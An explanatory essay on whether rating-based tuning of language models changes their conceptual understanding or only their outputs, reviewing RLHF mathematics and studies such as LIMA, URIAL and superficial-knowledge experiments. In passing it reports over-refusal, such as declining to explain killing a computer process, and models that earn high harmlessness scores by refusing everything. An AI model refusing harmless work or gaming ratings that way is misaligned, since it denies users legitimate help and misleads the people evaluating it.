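# Does training a language model to be helpful and harmless change what it understands, or only what it says?

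## How rating-based tuning works and what it is to understand a word

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers train such a model further before release so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. In much of this training, people or other AI models rate possible answers by comparing them, and the model is adjusted to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Raters favor helpful answers and mark down those that could do harm, such as abusive language or directions for making a weapon. The best-known method of rating-based tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

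Rating-based tuning changes what a chatbot writes, but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it changes anything else. A chatbot that never writes a slur after tuning may understand the word less well than before, or better, or it may understand it exactly as well and only be less likely to write it.

Ratings affect different words in different ways. A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group. The philosopher Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", a hostile term for Germans that was current in the First World War. Raters will mark down an answer that directs a slur at someone, although a historian may have good reason to quote one. "Bomb" is an ordinary noun, which raters accept in a news summary, but they penalise help with building a bomb. To "kill a process" is to stop a running program on a computer. A chatbot that declines to explain how to do this because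 the verb sounds violent shows what researchers call over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

### From text prediction to a rated assistant

Training starts with a neural network, a large web of numerical weights, and an enormous collection of text. Given the words "To be or not to", the network should assign a high probability to "be". When its prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the developers repeat this over trillions of words from websites, books and articles. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". A base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since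 lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised examples teach the base model to converse as an assistant. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them until it gives similar answers to similar requests. But good examples are expensive to write, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a better one.

The next stage therefore collects comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and detailed account from the AI company Anthropic, describes how paid workers chatted with a model that offered two possible replies at each turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The core dataset held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

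A second model, the reward model, turns these choices into a signal that also covers answers nobody has rated. It reads a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a single number. Its training rests on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

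Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 2 and 1 give about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time, and scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice is recorded without the reason for it, so one rater may reject an answer because it misuses a word and another because it sounds rude, and the two records will be identical.

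The language model then writes answers to a large stock of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. Too much of this does damage, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters; Bai and colleagues found its scores less trustworthy the higher they climbed. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

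total reward = r − λ · D_KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities differ from those of the model before this stage. It is zero if they are the same. The number λ sets how much a given divergence lowers the score. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

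Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It also uses a fixed copy of the starting model as a baseline, which limits how far the trained model drifts from it.

Tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. According to Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), pretraining the largest version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, took 3,640 units of computation, while training on the supervised examples took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. Tuning therefore used less than two per cent as much computation as pretraining. This doesn't prove that tuning changes a model only slightly, but it is one reason why some researchers think that tuning only selects among things the model has already learned. Bai and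 colleagues asked of their own work whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or narrows it to a portion of its existing behaviour, and called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

### Where "helpful" and "harmless" come from

Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced "helpful" and "harmless" as names for training targets in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where they proposed calling an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly because they are "simple and memorable". In brief notes on harmlessness, they wrote that the AI should not be offensive or discriminatory and should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. They added that what people consider harmful varies between cultures and depends on who is asking, and where.

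A few months later, Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the *more harmful* of its two replies. The reward model therefore learned a good deal about what to avoid, but little about what a good reply to a bad request would look like. They noted that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by flatly saying it cannot answer, which only requires recognising harmful requests. Some of their earlier tuned models recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure. A high harmlessness score is therefore weak evidence that a model has any grasp of why a request is dangerous.

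Developers soon began using AI models to do some of the rating. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with feedback from an AI model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for one such AI judge, which must answer yes or no to whether a response is harmful. It should consider whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids in a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". Most of this wording comes almost unchanged from the 2021 notes, where Askell and colleagues offered it as very brief remarks, but here it serves as a working definition.

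In 2026 human ratings are one of several tools for tuning models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists choosing between answers as a task for paid workers. But the company also trains towards a written constitution, a long description of the character and conduct it wants. Earlier Claude models use this document to write training conversations and rank possible responses for later models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the older constitution, a list of separate principles, with one that gives reasons, because it believes models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". At least one large developer therefore openly aims for understanding as well as good conduct, though it concedes that its models may fall short.

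Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without raters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for correct answers in the right format, and Türkoğlu reports that the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. No such program can check whether an answer is based on a sound understanding of an insult.

### What it is to understand a word

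Linguists have long studied what speakers know about their language, but *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) notes that no framework for studying competence in language models is generally accepted. Conceptual competence is a workable standard for single words and the ideas they express. It consists of five abilities, each of which can be checked with a short test.

| Ability | A short test |
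|---|---|
| Define the word | State what a bomb is in a way that covers bombs and leaves out rifles. |
| Sort cases under it | Decide which of these is a bomb: a land mine, a bath bomb, a firework, a device that failed to go off. |
| Draw the right inferences from it | From "Police found a live bomb at the station", conclude that people there were in danger, and do not conclude that it exploded. |
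| Tell its use from its mention | Distinguish a man who shouts "Boche" at a neighbour from a teacher who explains that "Boche" was an insult. |
| Apply it to new cases | On first meeting the phrase "kill a stalled download", work out that a program stops and nobody dies. |

Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means talking about the word itself, as in quotation. Some of the tests have disputed answers, but this isn't a flaw, because competent speakers also disagree about whether a land mine is a bomb and can explain what the disagreement depends on.

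In people the five abilities tend to come together, and examinations rely on this. A student who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether we can safely infer one ability from another in a machine too. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misreading. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the façades of the legendary Potemkin villages, when its f agrees with f* on the whole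 keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

To look for such cases, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked for a definition, which the models got right 94.2 per cent of the time. They then asked the models to judge whether examples fell under the concept, to produce examples that met given conditions, and to edit examples so that they did or did not qualify. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For judging examples, the paper reports a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the level of guessing, which means a little over a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that they did not rhyme.

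That last step suggests inconsistency rather than a consistent mistake, so Mancoridis and colleagues measured inconsistency separately. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query, judge whether its own output was an example. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for guessing, the scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

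The rates are dated because they come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and those of late 2026 are far stronger. The study also did not test people on matching tasks, so it relies on examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not have failed in these ways. Nor did it compare any base model with its tuned successor, so tuning may have played no part in the gap between defining a concept and applying it. But a few clear cases, such as the rhyme scheme, are enough to show that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. If a tuned chatbot defines a slur perfectly, four of the five abilities are therefore still untested.

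### Competence and performance

A language model's failures are no easier to interpret than its successes. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as what appears of that knowledge in actual speech, under the constraints of the moment. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates mismatches in both directions with a student who cheats and passes without the knowledge, and a student who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. It criticises researchers who study language models for almost always thinking of the first case and using the distinction to explain away successes.

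With tuned models, it is at least as important that a model can have a competence and fail to show it, like an anxious student in an exam. When a chatbot declines to say how a bomb works, the refusal doesn't reveal whether it lacks the knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may be unable to respond in the format a test demands and yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative continuations. Comparing a base model with its tuned successor by asking both of them questions therefore partly measures which one has learned to answer questions.

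*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats the information in a model's probabilities for strings of text as its competence, and its behaviour in response to a prompt as its performance. This distinction works well for grammar but is awkward for rating-based tuning. Tuning works by changing the probabilities of strings, so any successful tuning would change competence by definition. *XCOMPS* (2025) places probabilities halfway between performance and competence, and looks for competence itself in the patterns of activity inside the model.

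A model's internal activity is a better place to look, but Millière and Buckner stress that information decoded from it may be present without the model relying on it. To show that the model relies on the information, researchers have to interfere with that activity. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

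*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) measured both the outputs and the internal representations of base models and their chat versions. Instruction tuning improved performance but did not significantly change the competence measured internally. This suggests that tuning mainly changes expression. However, the tests dealt with grammar and with concepts in general. Raters' feedback is strongest on slurs and weapons, so we would need further evidence to conclude that tuning changes little there too.

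### What tuning could change

The question of whether tuning changes understanding runs together three possible changes, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Of the things tuning might change, the probability of an output is the easiest to observe. After tuning, a model is less likely to give bomb-making instructions when asked, or to use "Boche" as an insult. Even this change can depend on the prompt. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than the untuned GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but not when the prompt left that instruction out.

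A model's internal representation of something is a pattern of activity that carries information about it and can affect what the model writes. Tuning might leave the pattern for "Boche" unchanged and weaken only its effect on whether the model writes the word. Or it might change the pattern itself, for example by moving it closer to the patterns for other insults and further from the one for "German". Someone who read only the chatbot's answers could not tell which had happened. A developer has more evidence. Anthropic, for example, can compare versions of its models from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

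Tuning also affects how a model behaves in cases that no rater saw. Suppose that raters have taught a model to refuse help with bombs. It may also refuse when a request describes the same device without using the word, while still explaining how to make a bath bomb. Or it may help with the device when the word is missing, but refuse to explain bath bombs or how to kill a computer process. The two models' outputs on the original training requests would be identical, but the first would have learned to respond to the danger and the second to the vocabulary.

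Raters see only the text a model produces. On an online forum about AI safety, a reader of Ludwig Wittgenstein assumed that tuning would discourage slurs and instructions for bombs, but asked whether it would do anything about a mistaken conception of language. Wittgenstein had used the word "game" to argue that many everyday words have no single definition that covers all their uses, and that we must look at how people use them to learn what they mean. Another participant replied that the raters were probably paid workers with a list of criteria who had never heard of Wittgenstein, and asked how they would mark an answer that contained the mistake.

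Raters would not need philosophy to mark down the cruder effects of a misconception about a word. Any programmer would reject an answer that took "kill a process" for a threat. Raters could mark down a subtler misconception only if it showed in the text and they noticed it, and what Bai and colleagues report gives some reason to doubt that they would notice. Their raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

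## The view that tuning only selects among things the model already knows

Some researchers hold that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that tuning only changes how much of that knowledge it shows. A base model can already continue a request with an insult, an evasion or a good answer, and on this view tuning changes how likely each one is. A chatbot that has stopped writing the slur "Boche" would still understand the word as well as it did before.

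### Tuning as a change of odds

The mathematics of RLHF supports this picture. Training pursues a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If it found the best possible balance between the two, the tuned model would give each answer y to a request x the probability

p_new(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p_base(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the answer, r(x,y) is the answer's score, and β is the penalty weight (λ in the earlier formula). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually been trained on some supervised examples already, but the algebra is the same for a pure base model.

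A short calculation shows why this is the best balance. For any candidate set of probabilities p, the average score minus the penalty equals

β · log Z(x) − β · D_KL(p ‖ p_new)

The quantity β · log Z(x) does not depend on p. The divergence D_KL is never negative and is zero only if p and p_new are identical, so no other p can do better than p_new.

Suppose a user asks for a description of a German neighbour, the starting model has only three possible answers, and β is 1.

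| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Probability × exp(score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.6 | −2 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| A bland reply | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.46 |
| A good reply | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.42 |

The insult drops from the most likely answer to the least likely. The good reply has the highest score, but the bland one ends up slightly more likely because it started three times as likely as the good one.

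If two answers get the same score, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. So if one of them rests on a misread word and the raters do not notice, the tuned model will favour whichever answer the starting model favoured, by the same factor. Tuning also multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In this sense, tuning can only choose among answers the starting model could already give.

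That limit is loose because language models give every possible text a probability above zero, however tiny. In the example, an answer that started at one in a million would need a score of about 12.5 to become as likely as the good reply. With a small β, a much smaller lead in score would be enough. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by e^1000. The ideal optimum would therefore put practically all the probability on the top-scoring answer, almost regardless of its starting probability, but real training stops long before reaching that optimum.

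The formula also doesn't describe how a network reaches the optimum. It treats each request separately, but a model uses the same weights for all requests, so a change that makes an insult less likely in one conversation also affects replies to requests that no rater ever saw. The formula can't predict those effects. It also can't show what happens inside the model, because two networks can produce identical probabilities through different internal processes, so both questions need experiments.

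### A thousand examples, then none

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The paper proposed that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people, or roughly, a style. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model.

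Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and trained it on 1,000 requests with good answers, without using any ratings. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote 200 themselves. People then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with commercial chatbots on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues added just 30 conversations to the training examples, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned this in pretraining.

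Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test requests. It did worse when a user only implied the harm. For instance, it gave advice on a sedative to someone who wanted to drug the food of a neighbour's barking dog.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes URIAL, a method that uses a prompt instead of training. Some written rules and three sample exchanges go before each request to a base model, about 1,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5. The largest Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with this prompt, compared with 4.67 for the official chat version, which Meta had tuned with RLHF.

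The safety scores are more direct evidence of what a base model understands. The same base model scored 1.50 for safety with a plain template and 4.96 with URIAL. One of the three samples showed a reply to a harmful request, but when Lin and colleagues removed it and kept only the rules and a sample about renewable energy, the model still scored 4.88. It also scored 4.60 for helpfulness on ordinary requests, so it was not refusing everything. To apply a general rule about harm to particular requests, a base model must already have some way of telling which requests the rule covers.

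Lin and colleagues also let tuned models write answers and checked, at every token, what the base model would have written next after the same text. On average, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Names, measurements and other informative words mostly matched. Words like "However", "sorry" and "cannot" differed most often. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the base model would do alone, because at each point it was continuing the tuned model's text, and a good opening makes a good continuation more likely.

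Prompting also did less well in later tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared URIAL with the official tuned versions of nine base models on a standard test of two-turn conversations. The tuned version scored higher on average for all nine. GPT-4 averaged 6.50 out of ten with URIAL and 8.99 with tuning, and most of the gap came from the second turn. This was partly because URIAL's samples had only one turn each; two-turn samples raised one model's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

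Lake, Choi and Durrett reported a closer match in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). When they prompted base models with sample exchanges and rough hints about content, the answers resembled a tuned model's answers as closely as tuned models' answers resembled each other. But the hints already supplied some of the content of those answers.

### Following instructions after training on poems

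Even if base and tuned models differ on few tokens, choosing the right ones might take considerable skill. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by deleting the requests from LIMA's examples and training a small Llama 2 model on the answers alone. This model beat a normally tuned version in 43.3 per cent of comparisons judged by an AI model, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4 per cent. Nothing in this training connected answers to requests, so the model must have learned that connection in pretraining.

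The base model could usually match answers to requests before any tuning. Given a request, it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to some other request in 80.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.4 per cent for the tuned model. But the base model assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text than to either answer.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained models on a single kind of task. The model trained only on poems won 22.9 per cent of its comparisons, and the one trained only on school mathematics won 23.7 per cent. When users asked these models for a recipe, they largely got one. Training on chess games did not have this effect. Some companies now mix sample instructions into pretraining, so the researchers repeated the work with OLMo, whose makers had not deliberately included any, and reached similar conclusions.

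In a web account of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt uses chess to explain why agreement on most tokens proves little. A strong chess program might choose the same move as a weak one 95 per cent of the time, and finding the other moves could still be difficult. To test whether the changes made by tuning are also difficult to find, the team wrote a program of about 20 lines with three rules: make the end of the answer steadily more likely, penalise repeated words, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. They multiplied the base model's probabilities by the program's and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the operation in the formula for RLHF, applied token by token with hand-written rules in place of the reward. The combination won only 24.4 per cent of its comparisons, and Hewitt doubts that tuned models learn these particular rules. But a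 change that 20 lines of code can make does not require new knowledge.

The poems are also a problem for this view, because training on one kind of request changed how the model handled quite different ones, and the view gives no way to predict that. The change was welcome in this case and drew on something already in the model, but that may not be true of every kind of tuning.

### How much of tuning is restyling

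Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the shallow part of tuning separately in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model processes text through many layers, and the final layer converts the resulting internal state into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept all the earlier layers of a base model fixed and trained only the final one to imitate the tuned version. The altered model could choose different words, but it processed the text so far exactly as the base model did. They call whatever it gained from this training superficial knowledge.

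The table gives the share of the tuned model's improvement that the new final layer recovered, calculated from the scores Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Avoiding toxic text | Refusing harmful requests | Truthful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

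One of the mathematics problems is to find the total price of three dozen doughnuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes. The base model added up the prices per dozen and got $203. With the new final layer, it correctly calculated the three subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The tuned model gave the correct answer, $694. The new layer improved the model's method but not its addition. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier comparisons of tokens implied.

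The toxicity and harm columns are the most relevant to requests about slurs and bombs, and there the restyled models nearly matched the tuned ones. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the adjustment on the smaller Llama 2 model and attached it to the larger one, whose share of maximally harmful answers fell from 80 per cent to zero. A final layer can only use information in the state it receives, so the base models' internal states must already have distinguished these requests from others in some way.

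The distinction may have been crude, however. The harmful-request test included no harmless requests, so a model that refused far too often would have scored perfectly. The training questions also came from the same collections as the test questions. And the experiment established that a shallow change is *enough* to produce the safe behaviour, but Meta's tuning may not have worked that way. It could alter every layer, and it may have changed how the model represents insults or weapons even though it didn't need to.

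Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the argument based on LIMA. When they trained the smaller Llama 2 model on LIMA's thousand examples, its share of maximally harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 per cent, apparently because the examples, though mostly helpful, had taught it to comply with requests.

### Counting the bits

A small set of examples, a short prompt and a minor change to the weights all suggest that tuning adds little, but they are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. They describe a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that achieves at least that score on average:

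C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90 per cent of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to cope with English as well as arithmetic. But suppose that the program can read the weights θ of a language model, and that these do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, given θ) ≥ δ }

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, a program must be long to score high without the model but can be short with it. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

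No algorithm can find these minimum lengths in general, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The length of each program they found is an upper limit on the minimum. Each program consisted of a Python script and any data it needed, which could be a compressed prompt, compressed training examples on which the program then trained the model, or a small set of additional weights. Neither standard software libraries nor the work of finding the program counted towards the length.

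They tried this on school mathematics, translation from English to French, and instructions that a computer can check, such as a request to avoid commas. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. The base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations. The best scores for following instructions required programs of little more than 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, the smaller Olmo3 model's pretraining used nearly 24 terabytes of text.

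Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the smaller Olmo3 model never scored above 1.1 per cent in mathematics, whatever program they attached. After pretraining it could reach 67.6 per cent, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, the developers' name for all the tuning that follows pretraining, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely changed either model's score. The program needed for top performance had shrunk by a factor of about 500 for Olmo3 and about five million for SmolLM3.

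This is the best evidence so far that pretraining supplies abilities and tuning makes them easy to reach, but it does not show that tuning adds no abilities. SmolLM3's best score in mathematics also rose, from 58.4 per cent to 82.8, and no program that the researchers tried raised the pretrained model's score to that level. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, including material based on the training problems for the same mathematics test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that this could explain part of the effect. They also count only the first stage of training as pretraining, so the comparison includes the effects of an intermediate stage of 3.2 trillion tokens.

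### Does performance level off?

If tuning only selected a style, extra examples should soon stop helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that they went on helping. They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

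P ∝ D^(1/b)

On such a curve, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies performance by the same factor. If b were 5, that factor would be about 1.6.

They then sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. A model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems solved 46.5 per cent of the test, while one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples solved 14.7 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24 per cent. Preference ratings like these, which LIMA and URIAL relied on, can therefore make a change of style look like competence, and developers who use an AI judge to rate answers run the same risk.

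Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether models could use facts that were too recent for pretraining. They collected 100 news events and asked simple questions, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and two-step questions, such as who that artist's father was. With the news item in the prompt, a base model answered 34 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. A model that had first been trained on older multi-step questions answered 71 per cent correctly. That training included none of the new facts, so it had made the model better at combining facts.

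Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that performance keeps rising but deny that this refutes the hypothesis. They argue that very high scores may require any amount of extra information, which is why their definition always specifies a score. For example, a 151-kilobyte program brought the largest Olmo3 model to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs barely improved on that, so fully mastering the test may require far more information.

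Raghavendra and colleagues fairly answer one version of the hypothesis. They took it to mean that a few examples bring performance to its ceiling, but Zhou and colleagues had claimed only that a few could tune a model "sufficiently". It also remains unclear whether the later examples taught the model new reasoning or drew out reasoning it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues leave this open, writing that models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They used only supervised examples and left RLHF to future work.

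Vergara-Browne and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about what "superficial" means. They see no reason to confine it to the final layer, and they found that retraining only that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores. Chen and colleagues ask where in the network a change has to occur, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information it takes to specify the change. A change could take very few bits to specify and still alter the early layers, which compute what a sentence is about.

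### Slurs, and small changes with large effects

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and someone can do well at all of these without a sound grasp of any particular slur. Chen and colleagues came closer with their toxicity test, but it used a classifier to judge whether the model's text was toxic and didn't test the model's conceptual competence with a slur.

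A small amount of information can also have a large effect. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own results, a few hundred bytes were enough to more than double a model's score in mathematics. The instruction "Treat 'Boche' as a neutral word for Germans" is under fifty bytes long. A model that followed it consistently would define the word wrongly, fail to recognise hostility when a man shouted it at his neighbour, and use it in a polite letter to a German colleague.

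## The view that tuning changes what the model's words are about

A small change may be enough to make a chatbot behave safely, but real tuning may do more than it needs to. One engineering argument for this is that a model's weights contain no separate filter, so tuning must alter the same numbers that store its knowledge. A stronger, philosophical argument is that tuning can change what a model's internal states, and therefore its words, are about.

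### No separate filter

Supervised examples and RLHF adjust the weights that also encode a language model's knowledge and skills. Even before this tuning, the model isn't neutral, because its pretraining text reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) includes the common picture of a chatbot as a neutral base model under a removable layer of censorship. Companies do put filters around their models, but these are separate programs that check requests and replies, and companies can add or remove them without retraining the model.

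Lin's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which has both kinds of censorship. In DeepSeek's app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some censorship is also in the weights, and a sensitive question in the middle of a longer request can make the model drop its step-by-step reasoning. Since the weights are public, outside groups have altered them. Some trained the model further on factual answers to the suppressed questions. Others removed the parameters most associated with censorship and reported that the model then answered political questions and kept most of its scores on standard tests. Lin calls the censorship "substantial but partly editable".

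The second result also fits the view that tuning only selects. Removing parameters adds no facts to a model, so if the edited model describes the protests accurately, it must have kept that knowledge throughout.

Shared weights do not show that any concept has changed, and a little algebra explains why. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If tuning adds a change ΔW, the result is

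(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

When ΔWx is zero, the layer gives the same output for input x as before, even if tuning changed every number in W. Tuning could therefore change how a layer responds to requests for bomb-making instructions without changing how it responds to questions about the history of bombs.

A model can be given something like a removable filter. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze models that had already learned to follow instructions or do a particular task, then trained small controllers that shift the internal state at a few points. The controllers had 256 to 16,384 trainable parameters and could be switched off at any time. They performed competitively with DPO on three tasks: answering from a document that contradicts what the model has memorised, steering film reviews towards a chosen sentiment, and summarising.

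The same team also studied DPO by silencing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's tendency towards the preferred behaviour. On a single input, some components pushed towards that behaviour and others pushed against it. DPO reorganised these effects substantially and could weaken the opposing ones, but some of those persisted. A tuned model may therefore still carry out the computation behind a reply that it no longer gives.

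### How localised the change is

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the layers in which tuning has its effect. The study compared Meta's small base model Llama 3.2 1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated how strongly a model favoured the preferred reply y⁺ over the rejected reply y⁻:

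Δ log p = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

Chaudhury then copied the internal state of one layer at a time from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much this number changed. The middle layers had the largest effect. A statistical procedure that discards weak predictors kept only layer 8 (the layers are numbered 0 to 15).

This is thin evidence for a general rule because it comes from one pair of small models. The paper describes the tuned model as trained on supervised examples, but a chart labels it as a DPO model. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative, so larger shifts in that layer went with smaller gains.

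Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, covered more ground, with 12 combinations of model, training method and data. They studied ΔW itself, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into simple pieces in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the component of the layer's input along one direction v, scales it by σ, and adds the result to the layer's output along one direction u. In most of these experiments, ΔW had at most 64 pieces. The researchers called the strongest 16 the head and the rest the tail.

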